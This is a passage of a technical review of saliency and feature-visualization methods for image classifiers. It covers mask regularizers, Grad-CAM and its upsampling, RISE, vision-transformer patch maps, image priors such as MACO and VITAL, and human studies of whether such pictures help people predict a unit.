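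A method can also get a high soundness score without trying to explain any label but the top one. Phang and colleagues do not tell their masking network which label to explain, because people often want an explanation when they don't know the right label. It therefore returns the same mask for every label, and a mask made for the classifier's top label seldom supports another one. When Gupta and colleagues reused the top label's mask for all labels in their own method, soundness rose considerably and completeness did not fall. They call this cheating, even if unintentional, and propose also checking completeness for the labels the classifier did not choose. Phang and colleagues also trained some of their masks against a changing pool of classifiers, and they say these masks may be inadequate for interpreting any particular classifier.

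A truthful mask can also have low soundness. In one of Gupta and colleagues' pictures, an elephant and a zebra stand together, and a network may give nearly all its probability to "elephant". If "zebra" has a probability of 0.01 on the full picture and 0.90 once a mask hides the elephant, the zebra mask has a soundness of 0.01. Yet the mask correctly shows that the network can recognize the zebra. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to extend soundness to pictures with several labels.

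The scores also depend on the floor and on which masks are averaged. The mask in the earlier bird and frog example gave "frog" an average probability of 0.71. Its soundness is about 0.001 with the Imagenette test's floor of 0.001, and 0.14 with the floor of 0.1 used in some of the other experiments. In one test on CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues used the higher floor and averaged only over masks that showed 20% to 60% of the pixels. The strongest TV penalty in that test raised soundness only from 0.10 to 0.19, while completeness fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

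A perfect score on both completeness and soundness would not show that a mask marks the pixels the network used. For example, a network's score for "truck" might be the larger of two numbers, one measuring the cab and the other the wheels. In a photograph where the cab scores 5 and the wheels 4.9, the output comes from the cab, and deleting the wheels changes nothing. But a mask that shows only the wheels keeps almost the whole score, and it need not support any other label. If the wheels cover fewer pixels than the cab, the area penalty will favor that mask. Completeness and soundness test whether the visible part is enough for the label and for no other, but many readers infer more than that from a saliency map.

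### Other ways to limit a mask's shape

Another difficulty with Fong and Vedaldi's sum is that it adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, and there is no natural way to weight them against each other. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They fix the area in advance, for example at 10% of the image, and search for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score. They repeat the search for six areas from 5% to 80%, and report the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the full image. In one example, about 15% of the image scored higher than the full image.

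Building the masks from soft disks keeps them smooth without a penalty. Each active point on a coarse grid places a disk on the mask, and each pixel takes the highest value that any disk gives it. Ordinary blurring would fade a single active point surrounded by zeros, but taking the maximum keeps its value at 1. It also ensures that the mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the disk itself does.

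Sarpong and Commey say that a fixed area avoids sensitivity to the penalty's weight. It also makes masks easier to compare, since two masks of 10% show the same amount of the image. However, choosing the width of the disks still assumes something about the size of the evidence. Fong and colleagues write that no smaller mask scores as high, but they searched only masks made of such disks, and a ragged mask might reach the same score with fewer pixels.

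Smooth masks also cannot separate a fine detail from its surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a child playing a harp, in which a smooth mask over the strings also shows the child behind them. Their method masks the components of the image instead of its pixels. It writes the image as a sum of wavelets, which are small localized waves of different sizes, or of shearlets, which are elongated and point in different directions. Each component has a coefficient for its strength, which the mask multiplies by a number between 0 and 1. The search looks for a mask that keeps the class probability high with few coefficients and little brightness left in the image. For the harp, the shearlet version keeps the instrument without the child, which suggests that the network can recognize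 a harp without a player.

Kolek and colleagues define artifacts as edges in the masked image that the original does not have. An edge produces shearlet coefficients that stay large at finer and finer scales. A mask can shrink coefficients but not enlarge them, so they could prove that masking shearlets never creates a new edge in an idealized image with unlimited resolution. For real images, they compute a hallucination score, which is the number of new edge pixels divided by the number of edge pixels in the original.

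On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without smoothing had extremely high hallucination scores. One produced an artificial barn on a photograph of a barn. Extremal smooth masks scored close to zero. Wavelet and shearlet masks scored somewhat higher but had few visible artifacts. Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that each explanation kept by the share of the image's information it kept. Shearlet masks did better than smooth masks on all three versions of this ratio. The unsmoothed masks did best on one version, but Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because they contained edges that were not in the photographs.

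The hallucination score compares the explanation with the photograph, without involving the network. A soft blob in a random place would score near zero, so a low score is not evidence of faithfulness. A mask can also mislead by removing edges, as when erasing the left side of a handwritten 8 leaves something close to a 3 without adding a line. The theorem rules out one kind of artifact, so a researcher would still have to check whether the method can support wrong labels.

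### Recent mask methods

Researchers still use smoothness penalties, often to make explanations easier to read. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a network to produce masks that preserve both a classifier's label and its internal activations. The loss penalizes the mask's area, pushes its values toward 0 or 1, and includes TV with absolute differences to make the masks compact. Random backgrounds are used to test whether the visible part is enough. For one photograph of a dog, the mask kept only about 5% of the pixels.

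Suhail and colleagues also vary the penalty weights while keeping the classifier the same. With heavy area and TV penalties, the mask covers a small patch of a dog. With lighter ones it covers more of the dog and some background, and with a still lighter area penalty it covers the entire dog. Another mask in the comparison includes the dog's leash, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a shortcut the classifier learned from photographs of dogs on leashes. They may be right, but how much of the picture a mask includes depends on the penalty weights, so a better test would be to remove the leash and measure the change in the output.

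*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) extended mask optimization to models that write free-text answers to questions about pictures. The method first finds the words in the answer whose probability drops when the picture is blurred, then searches for the region that supports those words. The default weights are 1 for the L1 penalty and 10 for a variant of TV. For LLaVA-1.5 on one set of questions, the masks scored 0.811 on insertion and 0.366 on deletion, compared with 0.441 and 0.679 for Grad-CAM. The search optimizes much the same quantities, so good scores are partly expected. Xing and colleagues report that models sometimes give the right answer while focusing on irrelevant regions. This conclusion depends on the mask, and a strong smoothness penalty could hide a small detail that the model did use.

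*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a masking network and a classifier together, with equal weights on five losses. One is a smoothness loss, which the paper says was needed to remove high-frequency noise from the mask and soften its transitions. Training the two together also risks teaching the classifier to predict the label from the mask's shape.

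Compact masks do not need a TV penalty, however. SEAMS, the method presented in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), penalizes only the mask's area. All pixels share one budget, so raising the value of one lowers the others. SEAMS fills the hidden parts with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same image. At each step it also randomly crops, rotates, flips or recolors the result. A pattern that works only in one exact position therefore fails, which restricts the search without assuming anything about neighboring pixels.

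To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels, filled the rest with a noisy blend of their surroundings, and measured the class probability. On a vision transformer, it averaged 74.2% for SEAMS, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. These scores measure completeness but not soundness. They also depend on how the mask ranks its pixels. When the researchers ran the search for 500 steps instead of 50, the score fell from 79.6% to 73.1%, because longer searches give sparser masks that rank fewer pixels.

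Masks from repeated runs on the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87, whereas masks for two different networks correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. The method therefore responds to the network and is fairly stable. But when the masks explained a class probability, the overlap between two runs on the same network was only about 60% of their combined area, so several different regions can serve about equally well. Trędowicz and colleagues add that a region is sufficient only together with the filling around it, and a different filling could give a different mask.

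## Upsampling heatmaps from a coarse grid

Grad-CAM has no smoothness penalty, but its maps look smooth because it computes only a few dozen scores inside the network and then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image. RISE and most saliency methods for vision transformers also work on a coarse grid, though its effect varies between methods.

### One score per cell

A convolutional classifier turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The maps get smaller from layer to layer. In ResNet50, the last maps have 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

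Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that average each of the last feature maps over the grid and compute a class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If Aₖ(i,j) is the activation of map k in cell (i,j), and wₖ is that map's weight for "gazelle", the cell's score is

M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i,j)

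Apart from a constant, the class score is the average of the 49 cell scores. Setting all activations in one cell to zero therefore lowers the class score by exactly M(i,j)/49.

Many networks have more layers after the feature maps, and CAM does not work on them. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaces the weight wₖ with the average derivative of the class score y over all Z cells:

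αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i,j))

The maximum removes cells that count against the class. Programs then usually rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, so the strongest cell looks equally bright whether it contributed a lot or very little to the score.

### From 49 scores to 50,176 pixels

To lay a 7-by-7 map over the photograph, a program enlarges it 32 times in each direction, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat this resizing as standard post-processing. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, places each score at the center of its cell and blends linearly between centers. If one cell scores 1 and all the others 0, the value at a pixel dx to the side of the center and dy above or below it is

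(1 − |dx|/32) · (1 − |dy|/32)

for distances up to 32 pixels, and zero beyond. The area above half the maximum is a rounded diamond 32 pixels wide. It would be the same diamond if the network had responded to an eye, a fence post or a texture filling the whole cell. The network computed the height of the blob, but the interpolation formula drew its outline.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which benchmarks saliency methods on convolutional networks and transformers, attributes the square blocks in its heatmaps to the same upsampling.

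Getting a finer map this way requires changing the network. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to raise its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, added a new layer and retrained the network. The share of images for which it got the label or the object's location wrong fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

### Pixels outside the cell

A cell's score can also depend on pixels far from the square it covers in the heatmap. The region of the image that can affect a cell is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers form a single chain:

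r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers with filters 3 wide and strides of 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels, although neighboring cells are only 8 pixels apart.

The documentation of the software *receptive field* lists a receptive field 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, with cells 32 pixels apart. The field extends 241 pixels to each side of its center, and even for a cell in the corner of a 224-pixel image, the far edge is only about 208 pixels away. Each of the 49 scores can therefore depend on every pixel.

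*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows for simplified networks that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off from the center of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels have more paths to the unit. With four layers of filters 2 wide, for example, the five pixels in a row that can reach a unit have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to it. In a network trained on street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with noticeable influence was only about 150 pixels across. That is still about 70 times the area of one of the network's cells, which were 16 pixels wide.

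*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this matters for networks designed to explain themselves. These networks classify a bird by comparing each cell with stored examples of parts. They enlarge the map of similarities and draw a box around the highest 10% of its values to show the user where the matching part is. Sacha and colleagues changed only pixels outside the box, searching for the small changes that most weakened the match.

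| Network | Drop in match | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, trained with parts of images obscured | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

If the match had depended only on the box, it would not have dropped. The search looks for the worst possible changes, so the drop doesn't show how much the match depends on the surroundings in ordinary photographs. Training on partly obscured images made ProtoPNet rely less on distant pixels. Rebuilding it on VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, also reduced the drop to 7.0%.

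### Averaged gradients can mark the wrong cells

In some networks, Grad-CAM's scores for the coarse cells are wrong even before upsampling. Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations 4 and 1, and the network multiplies them by −1 and 5 and adds the results to get the class score. The first cell contributes −4 and the second 5. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 2 and gives the cells scores of 8 and 2, so the cell that lowered the class score appears brighter.

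In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) fix this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. In the example, this gives the correct −4 and 5. They prove that HiResCAM's scores are exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. The class score is then y = Σ w·A + b, with a separate weight for each activation. The gradient of y with respect to each activation is its weight, so the cell scores add up to y − b.

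The flaw does not affect ResNets, GoogLeNet or DenseNets, which average each feature map before the final layer. All cells in a map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. When several fully connected layers follow the feature maps, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to score cells correctly. The proof also applies only to cells, not pixels. Even when HiResCAM scores a cell correctly, the cell's activation can still come from a distant part of the image.

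Draelos and Carin compared the methods on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions of the cells for every type of object, while HiResCAM's error was zero by construction. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's maps suggested that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM's maps placed the evidence in the lungs.

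They also showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most types of object, workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of answers rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the dog, and 26% chose HiResCAM's. In these networks, averaging the gradients regularizes the map, making it more plausible but less faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues also count Grad-CAM's smoothing as a loss of faithfulness, but their reason is that the smoothed map describes a surrogate of the network.

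### Asking coarse questions

RISE maps have soft blobs too, but the coarse grid enters before the network runs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate each mask by setting the cells of a 7-by-7 grid to 0 or 1 at random. They enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the image by it, which darkens the hidden parts. They then record the class probability f and average the masks, weighted by these probabilities:

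S(p) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σᵢ f(x · Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

Here Mᵢ(p) is the value of mask i at pixel p, E[M] is the average mask value and N is the number of masks, which is 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the result is roughly the average prediction when pixel p is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse masks for two reasons. Hiding pixels independently could sharply change the output in ways mostly unrelated to the picture's content. It would also allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ different masks, compared with 2⁴⁹ for the coarse grid before shifting, so a good estimate would need many more samples.

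To see what the grid does, suppose a network's output is 1 if one particular pixel is visible and 0 otherwise, and give the masks sharp edges for simplicity. A point dx and dy away from that pixel falls in the same randomly shifted cell with probability (1 − |dx|/32) · (1 − |dy|/32), so RISE gives it a score of

½ + ½ · (1 − |dx|/32) · (1 − |dy|/32)

This is the same blob that Grad-CAM's interpolation produced, on a background of ½. It is correct for RISE, because a mask that hides a point 10 pixels from the decisive pixel usually hides that pixel too. The coarse grid determines which masked images RISE feeds to the network, and the map accurately averages the network's outputs for those images. In Grad-CAM, the program enlarges the map after the network has run, so interpolation only affects how the result is displayed. Learning a mask at low resolution, which improved soundness in Gupta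 and colleagues' experiments, also restricts which masked images the network receives.

A reader can still misinterpret a RISE map. In this example, the blob does not show whether the network used one pixel or a patch 32 pixels wide, because RISE never hides anything smaller than a patch. RISE maps also contain random error, and Petsiuk and colleagues show some noisy ones, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

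On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, compared with 0.677 and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE did better on both, but the deletion test blacks out pixels much as RISE's own masks do, which may give RISE an advantage.

### Patch maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into a grid before any other processing. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) describes ViT-B/16, which cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The network represents each of the 196 patches by a list of numbers called a token, and adds one more token for the class. The patch borders are therefore part of the computation, unlike the outline of an interpolated blob. But each attention layer lets every token take in information from all the others, so by the last layer a token can carry information from anywhere in the image. A map that places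 the token's score on its original patch therefore has the same problem that wide receptive fields cause.

Attention rollout, a common method, combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information flows from the patches to the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes it as empirically motivated but without theoretical justification. Researchers also adapt Grad-CAM by arranging the tokens in a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of such adaptations, found papers that called the input to Grad-CAM a "feature map" or "attention map" without identifying which of the network's representations they used. Papers still often interpret the resulting heatmaps as evidence that the network focuses on the relevant part of the image.

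*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests patch rankings directly by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked. The score is the difference between the average class probabilities in the two runs, so a random ranking would score about zero. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and BiCAM, the method the paper proposes, scored 0.38. Both rankings therefore contain information about the network. Because the test removes whole patches, interpolation within a patch cannot improve the score. As with masks, however, the network may also respond to the black squares that replace the patches.

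Results from convolutional networks do not always carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights gradients differently. The two were about equally stable in networks that mix information locally, but Grad-CAM++ became unstable in networks with dense attention across the whole image, and one of its maps was nearly empty.

### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

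In medicine, the outline of a heatmap matters because a doctor may take it for the outline of a disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven located the conditions less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

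A coarse grid alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a 20-by-20-pixel lesion lies inside a single 32-by-32-pixel cell. If the map marks exactly that cell, the overlap is 400 pixels out of a combined area of 1,024, or 39%, even though the network may have used only the lesion.

The network may also have relied on something outside the outline, like the grass around the gazelle. Draelos and Carin point out that classifiers have detected pneumonia from metal tokens in X-rays, and a faithful map of such a classifier would overlap poorly with the lungs. In Saporta and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. The size of the grid cells alone can't explain this, though the network may be more confident about larger findings. The comparison is good evidence against using these maps to locate disease, but it doesn't measure how faithful they are.

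### Showing the grid and testing it

Researchers can argue that a coarse map isn't misleading as long as readers see its true resolution. Srinivas and Fleuret give a reason to score groups of pixels, because a bicycle is still recognizable when any single pixel is missing but not when a whole wheel is. Drawing the map as 49 flat squares instead of a smooth blob keeps readers from mistaking an interpolated edge for the edge of a wheel. *Does Explainability Transfer?* prints this plain grid beside the interpolated map. For CAM, the squares show exact contributions to the class score.

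Drawing the map as flat squares avoids a misleading outline, but a reader may still assume that the pixels under a bright square produced its score, even though the cell's receptive field extends beyond that square. To test this assumption, a researcher can cover one cell-sized square of the photograph at a time, run the network again and record how much the class score falls. For a 7-by-7 map this takes 49 runs. If covering the brightest squares lowers the score much more than covering randomly chosen ones, the map is a useful guide to the pixels at that scale. If it doesn't, the scores may have come from elsewhere in the image.

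Selvaraju and colleagues show that, for one picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM closely resembles such an occlusion map and takes a small fraction of the computation. One picture doesn't establish that the two agree in general, so the check is worth repeating for each new network. Larger squares can also be useful. Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 runs if the square stays inside the image.

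Occlusion can also give misleading results. Covering one part of the image barely changes the output if another part is enough for the label, as with the truck's cab and wheels, and the pixels used to fill the covered area can add evidence of their own. Repeating the check with a blurred filling, and with several squares covered at once, helps to distinguish these cases from a map that highlights the wrong place.

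## Image priors in feature visualization

A mask can only hide or show parts of an existing photograph. In feature visualization, a program draws the whole image, so a regularizer has more influence on what the reader sees. Researchers also call the method activation maximization. If a(x) is the chosen unit's activation on the image x, the program looks for the image that maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

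where R is a penalty on the image. With no penalty, the search produces what *Feature Visualization* calls an optical illusion for networks, an image full of noise and high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly. In long runs, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appears, but the patterns dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, and part of the cause seems to be the checkerboard gradients of pooling and strided layers.

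Most papers on feature visualization propose a prior that makes the image more natural. If the prior is weak, the image can still be unlike any input the network receives in use. Strengthening the prior makes the image realistic, but it may then include things that merely tend to appear alongside what the unit detects.

### Penalties and random shifts

A toy unit shows how each of the weaker priors affects the image. Suppose an image consists of a coarse pattern of strength c, which repeats every 32 pixels, and a fine pattern of strength f, which repeats every 4. The unit's activation is c + 3f, so it responds three times as strongly to the fine pattern. The table gives the image each prior produces, with λ = 0.05 for the penalties.

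| Prior | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | 10 | 30 |
| Roughness penalty | 10 | 0.5 |
| L2 decay and random shifts | 9.8 | 0 |
| L2 decay, Fourier search stopped early | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| L2 decay, Fourier search run to the end | 10 | 30 |
| Spectrum fixed to that of photographs | 8 | 1 |

L2 decay penalizes the sum of the squared pixel values, here c² + f². It sets the picture's overall contrast and keeps the unit's three-to-one weighting of the two patterns. Without it, both patterns would grow without limit. In 2015, Jason Yosinski and colleagues combined L2 decay with blurring the image during the search.

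Blurring the image at each step has the same effect as an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, and total variation with squared differences works in a similar way. Suppose a unit responds to both a coarse pattern and a fine one with eight times the frequency. The penalty on the fine pattern is about 64 times as large, so the unit appears to respond mainly to the coarse one. These priors limit fine detail and weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter keeps more of the edges because it blurs within regions but not across their borders.

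Researchers still use such penalties. *SALVE* (2025) combines L2 decay, total variation and random transformations to visualize the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) adds an L1 penalty on the pixels to promote dark backgrounds. Because this penalty pushes pixels toward black, a black area is weak evidence that the unit prefers black.

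Random transformations instead move, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit afterwards can build up. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. In the toy example, random shifts of 0 to 3 pixels carry the fine pattern through a full cycle, so its effects cancel, while the coarse pattern keeps 98% of its effect. Using this prior means assuming that exact position and angle do not matter. If a unit does respond to a fine pattern in one exact place, the picture will not show it.

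### Searching in Fourier space

*Feature Visualization* also changes how the program searches. Any image is a sum of waves, and the program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. It scales them so that coarse waves change faster than fine ones. This doesn't change the objective or its optima.

In the toy example, suppose the program adjusts a number z and sets f = z/8. The slope with respect to z is an eighth of the slope with respect to f, and each change in z moves f by an eighth as much. With plain gradient ascent, the fine pattern therefore develops 64 times more slowly. When the coarse pattern has reached 86% of its final strength, the fine one has reached 3%. If the search runs long enough, it still ends at 10 and 30.

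The toy objective has a single optimum, but a real network's objective has many local ones, and the early steps influence which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also regularizes it. The paper's images kept improving with exponentially more steps, so the search had not finished. But with every other regularizer switched off, the change still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. In practice, the search was stopped after 2,560 steps, and a search that stops early can favor coarse patterns even if its optimum does not.

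The starting image can act as a prior for the same reason. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes latents in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The optimization starts from an image that the model generated with the latent turned up and runs for only 100 steps, so some of the final composition may be left over from that image.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that scaling the waves that make up an image was not enough for recent networks. With a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs, so the search can change only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves fall.

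For the toy unit, this fixes the strengths of the coarse and fine patterns at a ratio of 8 to 1, because the strength of waves in photographs is roughly inversely proportional to their frequency. The image would contain just as much of the fine pattern even if the unit barely responded to it. The prior sets the amount of detail at each scale, and the network determines how that detail is arranged. The arrangement, or phase, is more informative because people recognize objects mainly by it.

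*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO and claims that it ensures the image stays within the distribution of natural images. This claim is too strong, because an image whose waves have natural strengths but random phases is a cloudy texture that doesn't look like a photograph.

### Generators and diffusion models

A network trained on photographs can supply more of their structure. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, which turns a list of numbers y into a realistic image. Their program searches for the list that maximizes

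a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005, and keeps each number within a range typical of photographs. The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an image classifier, and the search can reach only images that it can draw. The pictures look almost real. The generator decides much of their color and texture, and its weaknesses show too, since it draws the faces of people and animals poorly.

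Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs, in which mowers usually stand on grass, so it could have added the grass. They report evidence that the overall structure of the objects does not come from the generator. However, they chose the settings that produced the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit.

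Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to showing a single best image at all. Under a prior of independent Gaussian pixel noise, for example, the most probable image is plain gray, but a sample from that prior practically never looks like it. They therefore draw several images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p is a diffusion model's approximation of natural images and β sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. At β = 0, the samples are ordinary generated pictures. As β grows, they activate the unit more and move away from the prior.

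For one latent in the vision model DINOv3, samples with moderate activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Samples with the highest activation consistently showed a ball. A method that shows only what produces the maximum activation would miss the court-like features.

Zhou and colleagues tuned their new method and MACO to reach similar activations on 100 latents. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged about 2.9 and MACO about 2.0, but the raters differed widely. One gave the new method 2.90 and MACO 2.77, and another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The ratings measure plausibility, since they record whether people see a common theme in the images. A diffusion model could add a theme that the latent does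 not detect.

### Matching the statistics of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and drops activation maximization. For a class unit, the method takes 50 photographs of the class and records how strongly the network's features respond to them in several layers. It then searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 5 and 1 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 0 and 6 in a photograph. The method sorts both lists and matches them by rank, which gives the new image targets of 0, 6 and 2. Each feature therefore has to be as strong as in the photographs, but can appear in different places.

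In this method, most of the new image's content comes from the photographs, and the program compares the two using the network's features. For a unit inside the network, the program uses the photograph patches that activate that unit most. It also weights each feature by its estimated relevance to the unit, so grass behind an animal counts for less.

When Görgün and colleagues applied these weights to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the color of its spores. Without the weights, it showed more of the mushroom, including the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between making the image understandable to people and keeping it faithful to the model's reasoning. Their main results for classes use the version without weights.

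They then tested how often two networks recognized the intended class in the pictures: the ResNet50 that the pictures were meant to explain, and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion, another method in the table, maximizes the class score and matches feature statistics.

| Pictures | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% |
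| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the class, so a high score from CLIP is partly expected. The ResNet50 column reveals little about the prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other things to the reference set, CLIP recognized only 47.3% of the pictures, but ResNet50 still recognized 99.9%, even though the prior had put the wrong content into them.

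MACO did much better in the benchmark in its own paper. Six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the pictures that Fel and colleagues made with it for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. Such scores depend as much on the settings as on the method. Görgün and colleagues used a different ResNet and other settings, and when they made MACO's pictures larger, ResNet50's recognition rate fell from 29.4% to 2.1%.

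Fel and colleagues also found that removing the random crops and noise from their search raised the score of the target class from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures were further from photographs of the class.

### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

Recognizing what an image shows is easier than predicting what will activate a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested prediction in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people saw reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs that activated the unit.

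People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs again helped more in a second experiment with 23 experts and lay people. When participants saw just one reference image, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

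The synthetic images clearly carried information about the units. But the task may favor photographs, because people can match one photograph with another by subject. If most of the references show dogs, people can often answer correctly by choosing the new photograph with a dog, even if the unit responds only to fur. Synthetic images are supposed to be better at separating fur from dogs.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this strength with a task. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. In one copy they covered the square that lowered the activation most, and in the other the square that lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. The study recruited 323 people online and kept 50 for each type of reference.

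People's accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images, which is still well above chance. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than ordinary examples.

Fel and colleagues adapted the task for MACO and analyzed answers from 174 people. Participants who saw MACO's images had about 2 to 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those who saw no images. That would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to between 75% and 79%. The older Fourier method gave no significant benefit. This is good evidence that a stronger prior can make the pictures more useful, but the study had no group that saw natural photographs. It also tested only class units. If the unit's class is peacock, for example, participants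 may only need to recognize a peacock in the picture and choose the copy where the peacock is visible.

In a similar test with 42 people, 95.2% of answers about units inside the network were correct with VITAL, compared with 88.9% with MACO. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who were not shown the images. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without the images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues changed the placement of the squares for their main experiment.

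### Networks that show one thing and detect another

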